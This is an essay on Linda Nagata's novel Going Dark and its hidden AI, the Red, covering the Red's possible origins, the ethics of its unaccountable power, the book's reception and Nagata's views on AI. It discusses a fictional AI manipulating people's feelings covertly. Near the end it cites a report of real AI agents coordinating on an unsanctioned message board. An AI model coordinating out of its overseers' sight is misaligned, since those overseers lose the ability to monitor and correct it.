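In one of the two theories the story mentions about the Red's origin, it began as a marketing AI that worked secretly. Burnam-Fink liked the idea that it had grown from an advertising algorithm and wanted to give people happy endings, whatever that might mean. Its original job would then have included changing people's feelings without their noticing. This theory might also explain why it chose Shelley, a soldier who starred in a popular show called *Linked Combat Squad*. An officer on the submarine recognizes his voice from the show, and Nicoll observed that ratings are a major part of *First Light*. Such a Red might sincerely try to please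 people, but pleasing them isn't always good for them, and an appealing story about a hero may require other people to die.

In the other theory, a defense contractor built the Red to search security systems for hidden back doors. That would fit the look-and-see missions, in which the Red targets a place simply because it can't get in. Its good works would then be closer to a side effect. One of the companies profiting from permanent war would also have accidentally created the program that now interferes with the dragons. Neither origin settles the Red's current goals, because a program that adapts can end up with goals its makers never gave it.

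Shelley suspects that the Red has several aspects that don't always agree, which makes it harder to call the Red benevolent. In Lightspeed, Liptak similarly described it as an intelligence but not necessarily an individual, with parts that might work against each other. One part could be trying to stop the helicopter while another tried to keep Shelley alive. Asking what the Red as a whole intends would then be like asking what a government intends when its departments are fighting each other, and there might be no single answer. People could still add up the good and harm it does, but they would have less reason to expect the next mission to resemble the last.

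Some readers concluded that someone outside is misleading the Red. If so, some of its worst decisions may not reflect its own aims, though its soldiers would still have to carry them out.

### Who should have this much power?

Even a wise and kindly Red would be ruling people who never agreed to it. Shelley tells Vasquez that the world has a new standard, under which everyone must be visible and accountable. His soldiers all run an app that detects lies, so they meet this standard among themselves, but the Red doesn't meet it. When Shelley insists that there must be a reason he has run into Vasquez in the Arctic, Kanoa tells him that he doesn't need to understand it. On Goodreads, Charles Cohen complained that the novel never works out what it would mean for everything except the Red to be transparent, even though governments so often use surveillance to oppress minorities.

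The best argument for the Red's power is that the alternative is worse. Nicoll found it discomforting that the main defense against scheming oligarchs in this future is a set of cold, inhuman minds with urges that humans don't understand. The first two books show how that could happen, since Shelley's unit sees no lawful way to bring Sheridan to justice. An AI that can't be bribed and has gotten into the dragons' networks can do things that the courts and the army apparently can't.

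But that justifies using the Red in an emergency, not letting it rule indefinitely. Human institutions in the trilogy haven't completely failed, either. The president pardons Shelley's unit because the public demands it. And the Red deals with one crisis after another but leaves dragons the wealth to cause the next one. Lightspeed argued that saving this world would take a larger revolution in who holds power, and that Nagata stops short of writing one.

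In "National Security Council", the officials can't agree on what the Red has done. Nobody gained anything obvious from the engineer's death. Interrogators had already used a neurological technique to get every secret out of him, so the killer can't have been trying to silence him. Revenge is possible, but the public didn't know that the government was holding him. The national security adviser wonders whether the murder was a warning. The ethicist suggests that it might be a chance to improve security, or to reconsider what the government does in secret. The president concludes that the Red may have several goals and that the officials may never learn any of them.

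The chairman argues that they don't have to. He wants the government to treat the Red as a "nonstate actor", a term for groups such as militias and corporations that have power in world affairs without being countries. The United States already spies on China and Russia, makes deals with them and prepares for the worst, and he would handle the Red similarly. The government would try to predict its actions, help with the useful ones and block the rest. The vice president points out that they could destroy a nonstate actor without political consequences. The national security adviser replies that Coma Day was an attempt to do that, and that removing the Red now would mean tearing down the Cloud and civilization with it.

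The chairman's approach of living alongside the Red avoids the question of whether it is good, and would work equally well for a friend or an enemy. But he also wants the government to put its resources into controlling or countering the Red as soon as possible, because "whoever masters it first" will have a secret way into most of the world. He says it is their duty to master it first. In the trilogy, though, the dragons hold power over the government, so if he succeeded, the main defense against them would probably work for them.

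## How have the novel and its AI been judged?

Most reviewers enjoyed *Going Dark*, but many liked it less than the two books before it. Their most common complaint is that three long novels end without explaining what the Red is or what it wants. Nagata had a reason for leaving this unexplained, but it addresses only part of the complaint.

### Critics and an award jury

In December 2015, a Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote that readers who loved the first two books would find this one "a fitting conclusion". The reviewer praised the action and called the camaraderie of men and women at war a highlight of the series. The magazine's reviewers had been more enthusiastic about the first book, *The Red*. Nagata (2015) reported on her blog that in October 2015 they named it one of the year's best books, one of only six titles in science fiction, fantasy and horror.

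Liptak was harder on the ending. In a Lightspeed column, Liptak called the trilogy excellent and its future "all too plausible", and found *Going Dark* as exciting as the earlier books. But Liptak thought the story halted abruptly and let its best questions "fizzle out", leaving unclear what the Red's endgame is, why it chose Shelley and how the story ends. Without answers, Liptak felt, the trilogy fell short of greatness. Liptak disclosed having already published a related story by Nagata in the anthology *War Stories* ("Light and Shadow", according to Lightspeed's earlier *Author Spotlight* interview with her). A connection like that might make a reviewer kinder, so the criticism carries some weight.

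Nicoll judged the novel more by its world than by its plot, and filed the review under "Military Speculative Fiction That Doesn't Suck". Nicoll stressed how uncomfortable it is to depend on inhuman minds for protection, but also found this future a believable mixture of old and new. The soldiers carry weapons a Vietnam War veteran would understand, alongside drones the size of dragonflies. Private space stations exist because billionaires will pay huge sums for them, not because the market has made space travel cheap.

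Barnes & Noble, which sold the book, published the most enthusiastic of these reviews, but its reviewer still thought the characters were overshadowed by the action.

The novel did best with the jury of the John W. Campbell Memorial Award for the best science fiction novel of 2015. It tied for second place with Adam Roberts's *The Thing Itself*, behind Eleanor Lerman's *Radiomen*, according to Locus' *2016 Campbell and Sturgeon Awards Winners* (2016). The other finalists included Neal Stephenson's *Seveneves* and Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora*. The science fiction news site File 770 (2016) named seven current jurors, including the novelist Gregory Benford and the critic Paul Kincaid. *First Light*, the Nebula nominee, had also been a finalist for this award.

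A jury of specialists ranked *Going Dark* near the top of 2015's novels, while many fans ranked it last in its series. Both judgments could be right, because the fans were comparing it with *First Light* rather than with that year's other novels.

### Readers on Goodreads

In March 2026, Goodreads showed 1,585 ratings for the novel, with an average of about 3.8 out of five. About 68 percent were favorable, with 359 readers giving it five stars and 714 giving it four. Another 417 gave it three, and only 95 gave it one or two. These ratings are probably a little high, because people who disliked *First Light* were unlikely to read two sequels.

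The written reviews are less warm. Scott summarized the plot as going on a mission, seeing it go wrong, barely escaping and starting again. Tim Hicks skimmed the action scenes, and Charles thought there were too many missions. Lindsay best explained why they drag. Readers start *Going Dark* already knowing that the Red thinks in alien ways, will sacrifice its soldiers and may not be a single mind, so the missions have little left to reveal about it. In *First Light*, by contrast, discovering that the Red existed was part of the story.

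Scott and another reader, Justine, also missed the relationships of the earlier books. The premise makes this hard to avoid, since Shelley has cut himself off from nearly everyone he loves. Publishers Weekly praised a different kind of relationship, the camaraderie among the soldiers. But Sorcered found the new squad generic, and so wouldn't have minded if Nagata had killed them all. The blog review *Going Dark by Linda Nagata* gave the book four stars out of five but complained that the fighting left little room for character development.

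While some readers wanted more emotion, Darlington30 called the novel the best of the trilogy because it spends less time on feelings and more on combat. Aildiin thought it was more polished than the other two, with a plot that made more sense.

### The dispute over the ending

At least ten Goodreads reviewers found the ending unsatisfying or felt it left too much open. The Red bothered them more than Shelley's fate did. Tim Hicks accepted what happens to Shelley, but felt that after about 1,400 pages readers deserved to know what Nagata thinks the Red is and what it is up to. On the book site StoryGraph, vinayvasan enjoyed 90 percent of the novel but then felt like the victim of a "bait and switch".

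Some readers suspected a commercial motive, but the evidence is against this. Sorcered accused Nagata of treating the series as a cash cow, and Bradley assumed that more books would follow. However, Nagata told Liptak in November 2015 that *Going Dark* completed her plans for this world, although she added "never say never". In *Writing Goals For 2016*, she planned one short story about the Red, which an anthology had requested, but her novel in progress was a stand-alone. The SF Encyclopedia's entry, updated in 2024, lists no fourth Red novel.

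Nagata also tends to leave her endings open. The encyclopedia's critic wrote that none of her stories seems to come to a permanent end, and that her 2003 novel *Memory* still has many incomplete strands. In the 2015 Reddit Q&A, a reader told Nagata that her novel *Limit of Vision* had seemed to lead up to a sequel. She replied that she probably wouldn't write one.

Nagata told Liptak that she wanted to keep to a soldier's experience of combat and the harm it does, and to avoid an "essentially spiritual" turn. This is a good defense against readers who wanted the Red to reveal itself. A soldier who receives targets without reasons might well never learn what the Red wants, and a scene in which it told him everything would be hard to believe. Nagata knew that this point of view limited her. She told Lightspeed that she wrote the short story "Codename: Delphi" because *First Light*, narrated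 by a soldier in the field, could never show the war as his handler experiences it. Her 2019 vignette about the National Security Council also leaves Shelley's point of view.

Her answer works less well against Liptak's objections. Shelley has every reason to ask why the Red chose him, since the question is about his own life. The explanation needn't be spiritual. Shelley could learn, for example, that a former marketing program had picked him for his television appeal, and the story would still be realistic.

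Realism doesn't excuse the repetition either, even though soldiers do go on one mission after another, because Nagata told Liptak that she was trying not to repeat the earlier books. And if the novel is about what a soldier loses to war, the people Shelley has given up are a large part of that loss. Scott and Justine felt the absence of those characters, so on their reading the book falls short of its aim.

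Some reviewers defended the ending. Despite the complaints about the missions, Scott came to like its openness. Rachel thought it answered quite a few questions and compared the rest to real life, where not everything is resolved. Alex, writing in Italian, was glad that it avoided the obvious solutions. Lindsay found Shelley's fate anticlimactic, like the end of many long military careers, which sounds close to what Nagata wanted. Tim Hicks suspected that Nagata had no choice about the ending, because every explanation of the Red that came to mind would have left her with no good options.

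### A story for defense thinkers

Nagata's linked soldiers also interested people who study real wars. On 12 November 2015, nine days after *Going Dark* came out, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, released a free anthology of fiction about future conflict. The Council's announcement, *War Stories from the Future* (2015), described the anthology as exploring defense issues "in a way that no white paper or policy brief can". The anthology, edited by the project's director, August Cole, includes Nagata's "Codename: Delphi", which shares its world with *The Red*, according to the author's note (Cole, 2015). In the introduction, General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, valued science fiction more for provoking thought than for predicting events, and urged readers to challenge the authors' conclusions.

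This is modest evidence of interest among defense planners, because the Atlantic Council isn't part of the military and was reprinting a story that Lightspeed had already run. The Council described the subject as "linked ground combat overseen from afar" and didn't mention a hidden AI, so it was apparently drawn to the squad and its handler. Science fiction connections probably also helped the story get chosen. Cole thanked Liptak and Jaym Gates, the editors of *War Stories*, for introducing many new writers to the project, and used their anthology as its model.

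Nagata told Lightspeed that real soldiers could benefit from a handler who filters battlefield information, if the lines of communication are "reliable and secure". The Red gets into Shelley's head because his lines are not secure. In *Links, News, and Recommendations* (2016), Nagata pointed readers to a news report about US Marines training to fight drones and to operate without communications. She thought it overlapped with the trilogy, particularly the last action sequence in *Going Dark*.

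### The comparison with *Person of Interest*

Shelley's job in *Going Dark* is much the same as John Reese's in *Person of Interest*, but on a larger scale. *Person of Interest* is an American television series that ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. In the series, programmer Harold Finch has built a surveillance AI called the Machine for the US government. The Machine gives Finch the Social Security numbers of people who are about to commit or suffer a violent crime, but it doesn't explain what will happen. Finch sends Reese, a former special forces soldier who is presumed dead, to find out and intervene.

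Liptak brought up the show in Lightspeed to explain the appeal of *First Light*. Both stories have characters who call an AI God, and Liptak was interested in how Nagata brought religion into such a technical novel. On Goodreads, Michael Burnam-Fink wrote that the show's later seasons handled the same topics "way better" than *Going Dark*. Burnam-Fink complained that Nagata had little to say about the Red's desires and used it mostly as a literal *deus ex machina* to move the plot along.

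The later seasons of *Person of Interest* present a clearer argument than *Going Dark* because they turn their machines into characters, which Nagata deliberately didn't do. They introduce a second AI, Samaritan, which debates the Machine through human proxies about whether people need free will or firm guidance. Finch, who built the Machine, worries about what he has made. *Going Dark* raises the same issue, but nobody in it can question the Red, and no maker has come forward.

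### Nagata's views on AI, and AI in 2026

Liptak also mentioned the show when asking Nagata why AI had become so popular in fiction. She replied that people will probably never meet intelligent aliens, so a homegrown nonhuman intelligence is naturally fascinating. "Strong" AI, the conscious kind familiar from science fiction, looked "as far away as ever" to her in 2015. Systems that were "not conscious, but still very clever" had already arrived, though, and she wanted to ask what would happen if that trend continued.

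That August, Nagata had been blunter about fiction's self-aware, humanlike computers. She told SF Signal that such a program becomes "a pain in the ass" and that this isn't a very useful change in practice. The Red fits her preference for clever systems, and the SF Encyclopedia calls it only "possibly a sentient AI".

AI has advanced a lot since 2015, and by the end of 2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks with little supervision. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents coordinating on an unsanctioned message board.

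Unlike the Red, today's agents have known makers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the origins of thirty leading agents, using public information and emails with their developers. It also found that most developers share little information about safety, so people can know who made an agent without knowing much about it.

A known maker gives people someone to hold responsible. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, treats an AI agent's freedom to act without approval as a design choice made by a developer, deployer or user. It argues that companies offering agents to consumers should owe those consumers a duty of loyalty, an obligation to put their customers' interests ahead of the company's own. Shelley couldn't claim such a duty from anyone, because nobody admits to having built the Red.
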